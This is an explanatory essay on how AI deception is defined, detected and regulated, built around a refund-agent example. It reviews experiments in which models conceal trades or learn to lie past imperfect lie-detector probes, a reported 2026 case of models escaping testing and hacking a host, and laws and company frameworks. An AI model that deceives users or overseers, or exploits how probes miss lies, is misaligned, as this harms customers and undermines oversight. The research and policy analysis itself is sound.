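A follow-up experiment tried to test whether the effect depended on what Amy would come to believe. Shkolnikov varied how complete Amy's records of the trade were and whether she would read the report. In the first run, the models failed checks on whether they had registered these facts. In a revised version, they still didn't properly distinguish partial records from the other conditions. The results therefore can't show whether the models were responding to the chance of changing Amy's mind or to something else about the sentence saying that she already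 knew.

Shkolnikov also tested where the deceptive strategy came from. The first prompt gave the model only its role as a trading system. The second added a goal of keeping the profits and a rule that honest reporting would forfeit them. The third also supplied the tactic of telling Amy that the trade came from public analysis. Compared with the second prompt, the third raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned in writing first, and Shkolnikov cut off the reasoning before it revealed the answer, the increase was 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

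The models evidently didn't work out the tactic from the goal alone, at least in this setting. They may still be able to devise deceptive tactics, and Shkolnikov hadn't preregistered this experiment. Because training can also supply goals and tactics, he concludes that no experiment he knows of has shown that a deceptive goal was the model's own.

It isn't clear that deception requires this last link. A salesman who misleads customers as his employer taught him to, to earn a commission his employer set, is still deceiving them. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside. The origin of the goal matters more for deciding whom to blame and what to fix.

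### What there is to find

In these experiments, researchers change the prompt and measure which answer the model prefers. They can also change the model's activations. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues found, in each of several models, a single direction in the activations that seemed to control whether the model refused harmful requests. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, and their general abilities barely changed. If deception had a similar direction, researchers could remove it from the refund agent and see whether the false messages stopped.

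Deception may not have a matching direction inside the model. "The agent is deceiving the customer" is an intentional description, in terms of beliefs and goals, while "this direction is active" is an algorithmic description of how the system computes its output. The two match neatly for refusal, but they don't have to. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent could usefully describe the program as fond of them, even though it may only search through possible moves and pick the best, with nothing inside it that represents a discovered attack. Searching its code for the fondness would be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

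A model might deceive people in several unrelated ways, so that a probe trained on one misses the others. Deception might also depend on simpler abilities that are easier to find, such as tracking what a customer knows or predicting how she will react, and a researcher could look for each of these separately. A system with no separable states of this kind could also be a problem for Thormann's definition, which requires g-beliefs and g-desires to be separable.

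Researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's internals assume that something inside the model determines whether it is deceiving. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is tempting to weaken the definition of deception until it no longer mentions the system's mental states, as Tarsney does. Someone who defines deception only by its effect on listeners can still use a probe, but has no particular reason to expect it to work.

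### Signs of a belief

An obvious way to detect lying is to look for a belief that contradicts what the model says. Early studies trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. One of them, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", described this as extracting the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes worked poorly on new kinds of sentences, and that information inside a system isn't a belief unless the system uses it. For example, a thermometer in a house carries information about the temperature even if the heating system doesn't use it.

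Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, went on to propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose a probe seems to read from the refund agent's activations whether it thinks a refund has gone out. The criteria would apply roughly as follows:

- The readings should usually agree with the payment records (accuracy).
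- A high reading for "sent" should go with a low reading for "still pending" (coherence).
- The same probe should work on other subjects, such as deliveries (uniformity).
- Changing the activations that the probe reads should change what the agent does (use).

Williams and colleagues explain that a representation can meet these requirements to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. The requirements have already influenced experiments. Marks and Tegmark built new sets of sentences to address the poor performance on unfamiliar material, then changed the model's activations to check that the model was using them.

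The last criterion is awkward to apply to a deceiver, because what it says doesn't reveal its beliefs. Its other behaviour can provide evidence instead. If changing the activations makes the agent remove the refund from its queue of pending payments, the representation is guiding its actions, regardless of what it tells the customer.

### Deciding what to flag

Researchers who found the right mechanism inside a model would still have to decide what to call it. Williams and colleagues imagine three such mechanisms. The first hides the model's ability to write malicious software whenever a regulator is testing it. The second makes the model withhold the home addresses of public figures. The third makes it withhold a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tell him to get emergency care. A detector that looked for concealed information might flag all three as deceptive, but developers should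 remove only the first.

Williams and colleagues use the example to argue that developers need ethics to tell acceptable from unacceptable deception. But on the traditional definition, the other two mechanisms needn't be deceptive, because refusing to tell someone an address doesn't give him a false belief about it. Developers who trained a detector to treat all concealment as deception would be deciding whether these mechanisms are deceptive without anyone discussing it.

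In the refund case, an investigator could distinguish HABIT from STRATEGY by testing the agent on unfamiliar cases, like the customer who is about to phone her bank. The agent's preference for "sent" should decrease under STRATEGY and stay the same under HABIT. If the investigator could also find where the agent represents what the customer can check, the investigator could change that representation without changing the prompt, avoiding the difficulty that arose with GPT-4 and the explosive.

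The investigator would then know a lot about why each agent sends the message, but she would still have to label the examples before training a probe. A team worried about models that outwit their overseers would label STRATEGY deceptive and HABIT harmless. The shop's complaints department would probably label both deceptive, since both leave customers waiting for money that nobody has sent. Each team could train a good detector from the same recordings, but the two detectors would disagree about HABIT every time.

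## What happens when a measure becomes a training target

An auditor could use either team's detector to watch the refund agent. The developer will be tempted to also train the agent until the detector stops flagging its messages. The agent might then become honest, or it might learn to mislead customers in ways the detector misses, and the detector's readings would look the same in both cases.

Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975, and it applies to training targets too. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners reward the factory for the number of nails it makes, so it makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switch to rewarding total weight, it makes nails that are more like lumps of steel.

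Suppose the shop trains its agent to send fewer messages that contradict the payment records. "Refunds usually arrive within three days" doesn't contradict them, so the agent can send it to every customer whose refund is stuck and still get a perfect score. Before training, counting false statements may have been a good way to estimate how many customers the agent misled, because it misled them by making false statements. After training, it no longer makes false statements but may still mislead customers. This is a more serious problem for operational definitions than any mismatch with ordinary usage, since a measure can pass every test of construct validity before training and fail afterwards.

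### Formulas that withstand pressure

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doesn't think such failures are inevitable. He calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its "True Name" if it captures the concept well enough to keep working however hard someone optimises against it.

His example is a secure device that gives off radio signals. Its designers make sure the signals have zero correlation with the secret data inside, but an attacker recovers some of the data anyway, using more complicated statistics. Zero correlation was only a proxy for leaking no data. If the designers had instead ensured zero mutual information between the signals and the data, no analysis of the signals could have helped the attacker.

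A small case shows the difference. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal Y be X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of X times Y, which is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3. The correlation is therefore zero. But Y is 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time, and X determines it completely, so the information that Y carries about X is the whole of Y's own uncertainty:

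I(X; Y) = (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.92 bits

An attacker who guesses X without seeing Y is right a third of the time. One who sees Y is right two thirds of the time, because Y = 0 reveals X and Y = 1 leaves only two options. The device would pass a rule requiring zero correlation but fail one requiring zero mutual information.

Wentworth wants formulations like this for goals, optimisation and other components of agency. He suggests that researchers could use one for goals to inspect a trained system directly and see whether it had a goal they didn't intend.

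Nobody has such a formulation of deception or intent. The formal tests described earlier are the nearest candidates, and they have gaps that training could exploit. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, for instance, a lie doesn't count as intentional if the agent had a second, equally good lie available. An agent trained to do well on that test could keep lying as long as it always had another equally good lie available.

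Even a perfect formula has to be applied to something measurable. One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that a finite sample cannot confirm that mutual information is zero. For example, two fair coins tossed three times each may both come up heads, heads, tails. Treating those three pairs of results as representative gives 0.92 bits of shared information, the same as in the leaking device, although the coins are independent. The replies were that engineers always work within tolerances, and that they can design for near-zero leakage, for instance with a thick enough lead wall, without being able to measure it in every possible system.

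The shop has an option of that kind, which is to stop the agent from writing about payments and show customers the payment record itself. The record might still be wrong, as in ERROR, but the agent would have much less opportunity to mislead anyone about it. Most uses of chatbots are harder to restrict in this way.

### When a proxy is good enough

In the same discussion, Wentworth pointed out that a rough measure isn't necessarily a bad target. If a proxy is always within ε of an outcome's true value, the outcome with the highest proxy score has a true value within 2ε of the best possible. At worst, the proxy overrates the chosen outcome by ε and underrates the best one by ε. Trouble arises only if the proxy is badly wrong about some outcomes and optimisation selects one of them.

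The usual evidence for a deception score falls well short of this requirement. A high correlation with human ratings shows that the score is about right for the conversations people rated, but it provides little evidence about the unusual conversations a model might produce after training to lower the score.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines what happens when a proxy leaves out part of what matters. In his simplest example, true value is the sum of two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. For a support agent, x could be the accuracy of its statements and y could be how much necessary information it gives customers.

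| | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| A good starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A poor starting point | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After maximising x alone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Maximising accuracy alone leaves no resources for y. Customers end up worse off if the agent started at (3, 3), but slightly better off if it started at (2, 2), even though the agent now tells them almost nothing.

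The model comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that full optimisation of the proxy always drives the omitted features to their minimum. Neth adds that this leaves things worse than they were if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Most chatbots seem to meet this condition, since they are at least somewhat informative. But the theorem describes the result of full optimisation, not how soon the damage starts, and training may stop long before optimisation is complete.

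Neth considers changing the proxy as it starts to fail, or stopping once things get worse. Both remedies require noticing that things are getting worse, which is difficult if people used a proxy because the real thing is hard to measure.

### A model trained to lower its deception score

After comparing the five scores described earlier, Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to lower belief misalignment, which is how much each message changes the listener's distance from the truth. The model played the house seller, and they tested the trained model on conversations they had held back from training.

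| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning against the score | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The reported 77.6% reduction in deception is the drop from 0.49 to 0.11. Compared with the starting model, the drop is 74%. Because the scores are rescaled, both percentages depend on where the scale puts zero, much as they would for temperatures in Celsius.

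The more important problem is that the same score served as both the training target and the test. The model learned to lower the score in new conversations about houses, but this doesn't establish whether people would find those conversations less deceptive. The 20 human raters helped choose the score, but Abdulhai and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained model in the paper or on their project page.

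The model could have lowered its score without becoming honest. Suppose a buyer wrongly assumes that a house has a garage and a basement. An honest seller corrects both mistakes over four messages and scores −2/4 = −0.5. A second seller sends a single message, admitting that there is no basement but falsely assuring the buyer that there is a garage. This seller corrects only one mistake but scores −1/1 = −1, which counts as less deceptive. I don't know of any evidence that the trained model did this, but we couldn't tell from the averages in the table. Asking people to rate a few dozen of its conversations would be an inexpensive way to find out.

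The fall in task reward is also hard to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the training worked "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but the reward fell by about a quarter. Some of that drop may be a proper result of honesty, if the original model won over buyers with false claims. The version fine-tuned on filtered conversations kept almost all of its reward and lowered the score to 0.25, so a shop might reasonably prefer it.

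### Training against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) separated the training target from the test. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened lately.

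They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated reviewers gave an unflagged lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a lie flagged by the probe −1, so a model could score highest by telling lies that the probe missed. A separate language model then judged whether the trained model's answers contradicted the background facts. Its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

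The outcome depended heavily on the share of lies the probe caught and on the training method. One method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score best. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, a model trained this way lied in 8% of its answers. With a probe that caught 57%, it lied in 93%, and the probe flagged almost none of its answers. Lying became widespread when the probe caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. Another method, DPO, trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, so the model has less chance to discover what the probe misses. With realistic probes, models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers.

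Penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour also helped. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to a model where around 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. At the weakest setting, every answer began with "Responding with caution" and continued with something vague about initial reports.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, and found that the method worked better as models grew. With a probe that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The drop is encouraging, but 14% is still a lot. If the model's lies had resembled those in the data, a probe that misses one lie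 in a hundred should have left undetected lies in at most about 1% of answers. Training presumably pushed the model towards the kinds of lie that the probe was bad at catching.

The probes also transferred poorly. When set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets, including MASK, flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. Those probes still kept undetected lies down, but a developer would soon give up on a method that required reviewing half of all honest answers by hand.

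### Training models to confess

Other researchers reward honesty directly. In one method, a model gives an answer, someone asks whether it was truthful, and the model learns to admit when the answer was wrong. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li, 2026) compares two versions of this training for GPT-4.1, one using wrong answers from outside that the model would never have given itself and the other using the model's own mistakes.

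Both versions readily admitted errors under conditions like those in training. The researchers then instructed the models to argue for a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, and measured how much more often each model confessed to wrong answers than to right ones. The gap was 48 percentage points for the version trained on outside mistakes, but only 5 for the version trained on its own mistakes, about the same as for the untrained model. The two versions differed even more when the models played tutors with a secret aim, such as getting a student's email address, and had to say afterwards whether they had one.

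A developer who tested only under familiar conditions would have judged both models honest. But the version whose honesty transferred had become much less reliable. It gave wrong answers to 48% of a set of factual questions that the original model could answer, compared with 11% for the other version. Chaurasia and colleagues blame the outside mistakes, because the training also taught the model to give wrong answers. The experiment used one model and mostly a single training run, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, a company that reported only the confession scores would omit the loss of accuracy, which its customers care about.

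Evidence that training backfires needs checking too. A paper published in 2025 reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, had taught language models to mislead the people rating them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they think may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. But that incentive may not lead a model to mislead people, and Goodhart's law gives no estimate of how much training that would take.

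### Does a definition need to survive an adversary?

The radio example includes an attacker looking for leaks. Some people debating Wentworth's argument online doubt that every safety property faces anything similar. A support agent may not be trying to defeat its deception score, and gaps in a definition may not matter if nothing is searching for them.

Cundy and Gleave's results answer part of this objection. Training reinforced whatever answers scored well, including some lies that the probe missed, so their models didn't need to want to fool the probe. But the results also count against the idea that a perfect definition, or True Name, of deception is necessary, because a fairly accurate probe, a cautious training method and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model produced mostly honest models without one.

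The amount of optimization pressure on a score therefore matters. A score is under little pressure if a regulator uses it once, on a finished product. It is under more if the company tries 20 versions and releases the one that scores best, even if no version was trained on the score. Reinforcement learning against the score applies the most pressure, and that pressure probably increases as models become more capable.

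Cundy and Gleave also recommend monitoring with measures kept out of training. This is sensible, but such a measure has to catch deception that the training target misses. Their own check tests for contradictions with the background facts, so it would miss a model that had learned to mislead people with true statements. The check would also stop being independent if developers kept retraining their models until they passed it.

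Wentworth concedes that people sometimes solve such problems without the right formula. Competitive markets and reputations gave builders decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But he worries that failed AI training might look fine until it is too late to correct. Buyers can see that a nail is useless, but a customer with a false belief about her refund may not find out for weeks.

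Under Bridgman's principle, the probe's reading would define deception, and the model that lied in 93% of its answers would have been almost perfectly honest. Cundy and Gleave could call it deceptive because they also checked whether its answers contradicted known facts. That check is an operational definition too, so the argument gives developers a better reason to keep several different measures than to wait for a perfect one. For example, the shop could train its agent on the payment records and then phone a sample of customers to ask whether they think their money has been sent.

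## How laws and company policies define the terms

If the shop phones its customers and finds that its agent misled some of them, a regulator or a court may have to decide whether the shop broke the law. Neither can wait for researchers to agree on what deception is. Legislators and companies have written rules without that agreement, and most of these rules don't require anyone to determine what an AI system believed or wanted.

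### Misleading a reasonable customer

US law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* sets out its test for deception. As the FTC (2016) restated the test, what a company says, leaves out or does counts as deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide.

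The FTC's test for deception does not require intent. The agency also doesn't need to find a customer who was fooled, only to show that the message was likely to mislead. Tarsney's definition also focuses on the listener, but it depends on what she would conclude after seeing all the available evidence. The FTC considers how a reasonable person would take the message, which an official can often judge by reading it.

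All four versions of the refund case seem to meet the test. A reasonable customer will believe "Your refund has been sent", and the message is material because she will probably stop asking for her money. The test isn't limited to advertising, since the 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services as an example of a deceptive practice. The test could also cover "Refunds usually arrive within three days", if the shop sends that to customers whose refunds are stuck.

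The drawback is that the shop in ERROR gets the same label as the shop in ROLE, although most people would say that the first made a mistake and the second lied. The FTC can consider this difference when it decides which companies to pursue. But someone who reads only that a company engaged in "deceptive" practices can't tell whether it lied or made a mistake.

### Manipulation in the EU's AI Act

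Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under Recital 29, which explains the ban, this can include harm to someone's financial interests.

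The words "or the effect" let a regulator act without proving that anyone aimed to distort people's behaviour. But "purposefully" seems to require such an aim. Guidelines published by the European Commission in February 2025 partly resolve this. According to the law firm Freshfields, they count a technique as purposefully manipulative if its makers designed it to influence behaviour or if it "objectively" aims to do so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. The guidelines treat a technique as deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do.

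An aim is "objective" if a regulator can identify it from the technique without asking what anyone intended. Pepp and colleagues make a similar proposal, that an influence is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people.

The Act doesn't adopt any one of the philosophers' theories of manipulation, and a company can't tell from its text exactly where the boundary lies. It leaves "subliminal techniques" undefined. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines use the text to characterise them as covert techniques that bypass people's rational defences. Yet the recital also covers people who know that someone is using such a technique on them and can't resist it. It also describes deceiving people by "nudging them into decisions", which most philosophers would call manipulation rather than deception, if they called it either.

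In practice, whether the ban applies depends largely on the requirement of significant harm. A late refund for a pair of shoes is very unlikely to meet it. Suppose instead that the agent handles deposits for university places, and students lose their places because they thought they had been repaid and didn't chase the money. The ban would then clearly cover ROLE, because the operator chose the false message. It would probably cover STRATEGY too, even if nobody designed the trick, because the effect is enough. In HABIT, the developer could argue that the false beliefs were an incidental result of rewarding a reassuring tone. The ban probably doesn't cover ERROR, because a wrong database entry is unlikely to count as a technique.

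### Deceiving the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is concerned with catastrophes. It requires the developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The text enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes one kind of incident that involves deception. A developer must report it if:

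1. A frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
4. The manner in which it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. None of the four refund agents poses a risk close to that scale, and all of them mislead the customer rather than the developer. Even if the agent in STRATEGY also falsified its logs to hide the trick, the clause would apply only if the falsification showed that a catastrophic risk had become more likely.

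The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques". The phrase "to subvert" also refers to the model's purpose, which formal tests of intent try to measure and researchers have struggled to establish in experiments. Because of the 15-day deadline, a developer may have to judge that purpose long before researchers could. The law requires a yearly review of three definitions, including that of "frontier model", to keep up with scientific developments. It requires no such review for "deceptive techniques", although researchers disagree much more about deception than about counting computing operations.

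The exclusion for evaluations makes some sense, because developers try to provoke deception in order to study it and might do so less often if they had to report every success. But much of the existing evidence of strategic deception comes from such tests. A model that deceives its overseers only in one of these tests could still be dangerous, and this clause wouldn't require the developer to report it. The exclusion covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer might still have to report a model that falsified records during a test of its programming skills.

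In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this a mistake. The hack may have fallen outside the law because SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and counts deception only if its target is the developer. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

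The table shows which versions of the refund case each rule would probably cover.

| Rule | ERROR | HABIT | ROLE | STRATEGY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for an ordinary refund | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, if the harm were significant | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | Probably |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No |

The rules differ mainly because they serve different purposes. The FTC's test protects ordinary consumers, Article 5 bans a few very harmful practices, and SB 53 is meant to alert the state to possible disasters. A company could truthfully say its agent used no "deceptive techniques" under SB 53 while the FTC was pursuing the company for deception.

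### Whose intent?

Many other laws do depend on intent. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a harmful act. This requirement protects people who make honest mistakes, such as a woman who takes a stranger's umbrella because she thinks it is hers. It also allows courts to punish murder more severely than a careless killing. Tort law, which lets people sue for harm, often requires only carelessness, but its definition of fraud is close to the traditional definition of lying. To win a fraud claim, a customer generally has to show that the defendant made a statement knowing it was false, or not caring whether it was true, and meant her to rely on it.

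In ROLE, a person wrote the false message, so a court can ask what that person knew. In STRATEGY, perhaps nobody at the shop or the developer knew about the trick, and it is disputed whether the agent has intentions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, so laws that depend on intention "might immunize the use of AI programs from liability".

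They propose treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions and holding the people behind them to objective standards, which many parts of the law already use. A court would ask whether the shop and the developer had behaved as reasonable companies would, including whether they had tested the agent on customers who couldn't check their accounts and whether anyone had looked into the first complaints. The court wouldn't need to distinguish HABIT from STRATEGY, which could take a long series of experiments. It could still consider intent where a person was involved, as in ROLE.

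Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after he had travelled, which was wrong. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had meant to mislead anyone.

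Objective standards don't guarantee a remedy, however. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because Walters hadn't shown that the company was negligent, or that it knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk. The court also thought that a reasonable reader would not have taken the claim as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. If courts generally reason this way, a company could reduce its liability by adding warnings without making its chatbot more accurate.

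Other legal scholars think the law should sometimes attribute intent to AI systems. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and formed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of intent and responsibility, which "can operate without status". A court could then attribute the conduct to a developer, a company that deploys the system, or a user.

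Both sides would hold people or companies responsible, but they disagree about whether a court should have to determine anything about the system's aims. Gervais and Nay's approach would let the law treat STRATEGY more seriously than HABIT, as it treats fraud more seriously than carelessness. It could also help a customer whose claim would otherwise fail because everyone involved had taken reasonable care. But someone would have to prove that the agent in STRATEGY was trying to give the customer a false belief, and the customer would seldom have access to the model or the money for experts. Kneer and Stuart's results also suggest that jurors might blame the humans less if told that an AI system acted intentionally.

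Lawmakers sometimes avoid defining these terms for AI by imagining a human in the system's place. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns of AI agents that do things that would be illegal if people did them, and says developers should design agents to obey the law.

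The comparison works well for crimes defined mostly by what someone does, but less well for theft by false pretences, which depends on what the thief knew and intended. If we picture an employee sending the messages in STRATEGY, we naturally suppose he means to cheat people. For HABIT, we might picture someone who types the same reassuring sentence all day without looking at the records. We have already decided most of what the comparison was meant to settle when we choose which employee to imagine.

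### A pass mark for honesty

Company policies can have legal force too. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law lets them choose most of the thresholds, so others can end up judging a company by its own operational definition.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, chose an unusually exact one. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made it a condition of releasing a model that its dishonesty rate be below 1 in 2 on MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the condition in December and said that the document complied with the California law.

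The table shows the rates that xAI has reported since then.

| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK with role-play excluded | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK with role-play excluded | 1.90% |

A model that lies in 49% of MASK's scenes passes xAI's condition, though the older Grok 2 would have failed it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest made it lie less, but both configurations of Grok 4.1 still did worse on the test than Grok 4. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized xAI for using MASK to manage the risk of catastrophic misalignment, saying the test has "almost nothing to do" with that risk.

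The model card defines deception as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", which requires both knowledge and intent. MASK checks for something like the knowledge but not the intent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the same definition and suggests that the model's lower rate may be due to better instruction-following, which isn't quite the same as honesty. If an operator told such a model to say that every refund had been sent when some had not, better instruction-following would make it more likely to make the false statement.

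Later cards changed the grading. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a version of the test that doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This answers a reasonable criticism of MASK, but the 0.67% figure can't be compared with the earlier ones. The result also depends on how the grader recognises role-play. If an agent like the one in ROLE repeats a false claim its operator told it to make, the grader might not count it as a lie, even though a real customer would believe it.

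xAI has since dropped the pass mark. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from June, mentions neither MASK nor any numerical threshold, and describes the final decision as an overall judgment based on all the evidence. The Grok 4.5 card calls the dishonesty rate "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* then reported a rate nearly three times as high. It is still low, but the framework gives readers no figure that would tell them when to worry.

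Judging all the evidence is better in principle than relying on one narrow test, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this complaint because OpenAI had promised something specific. It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise if it promised only to use good judgment.

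### Harmful manipulation

Companies are more cautious about quantifying manipulation. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which also governs Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. These include an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

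This definition concerns what a model could do for someone who misused it, so Google doesn't have to establish any intent to manipulate on the model's part. But the definition doesn't explain what makes a capability "manipulative", so a model that relied on excellent arguments might also qualify. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both the effects and the tactics that Akbulut and colleagues studied, but the framework sets no threshold score on either for reaching the level. Google says the level may change substantially as research develops.

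None of the four agents in the refund case would come close to the level, because a false message about a refund isn't severe harm. Under the framework, Google also tracks whether a model has enough "stealth" to get around basic oversight. Stealth covers much of what SB 53 calls deceptive techniques, but Google describes it as an ability and so doesn't need to decide whether a model with stealth is deceiving anyone.

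xAI has used a simpler test of manipulation, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without saying it first. Grok 4.20 won only 8% of these games, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk, while admitting that the test was "particularly simple". The Grok 4.1 card had also listed sycophancy under the heading "Manipulation". The Grok 4.20 card gave sycophancy its own heading, so anyone comparing the companies' "manipulation" results would need to check what each card put under the word.

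xAI and OpenAI have started to use the same label, "harmful manipulation." xAI's 2026 framework credits the term to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses it as the name of a risk tier. The shared label makes the documents easier to compare, but the companies could still reach different verdicts on the same model.

### Instructions to the model

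Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these use much broader definitions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should not create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framing. This standard applies to sincere assertions, so lines in a story or a role-play that a user has set up don't count as lies. The constitution describes manipulation as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypasses someone's rational agency. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that by default a model should not mislead users, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. They also say the model should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

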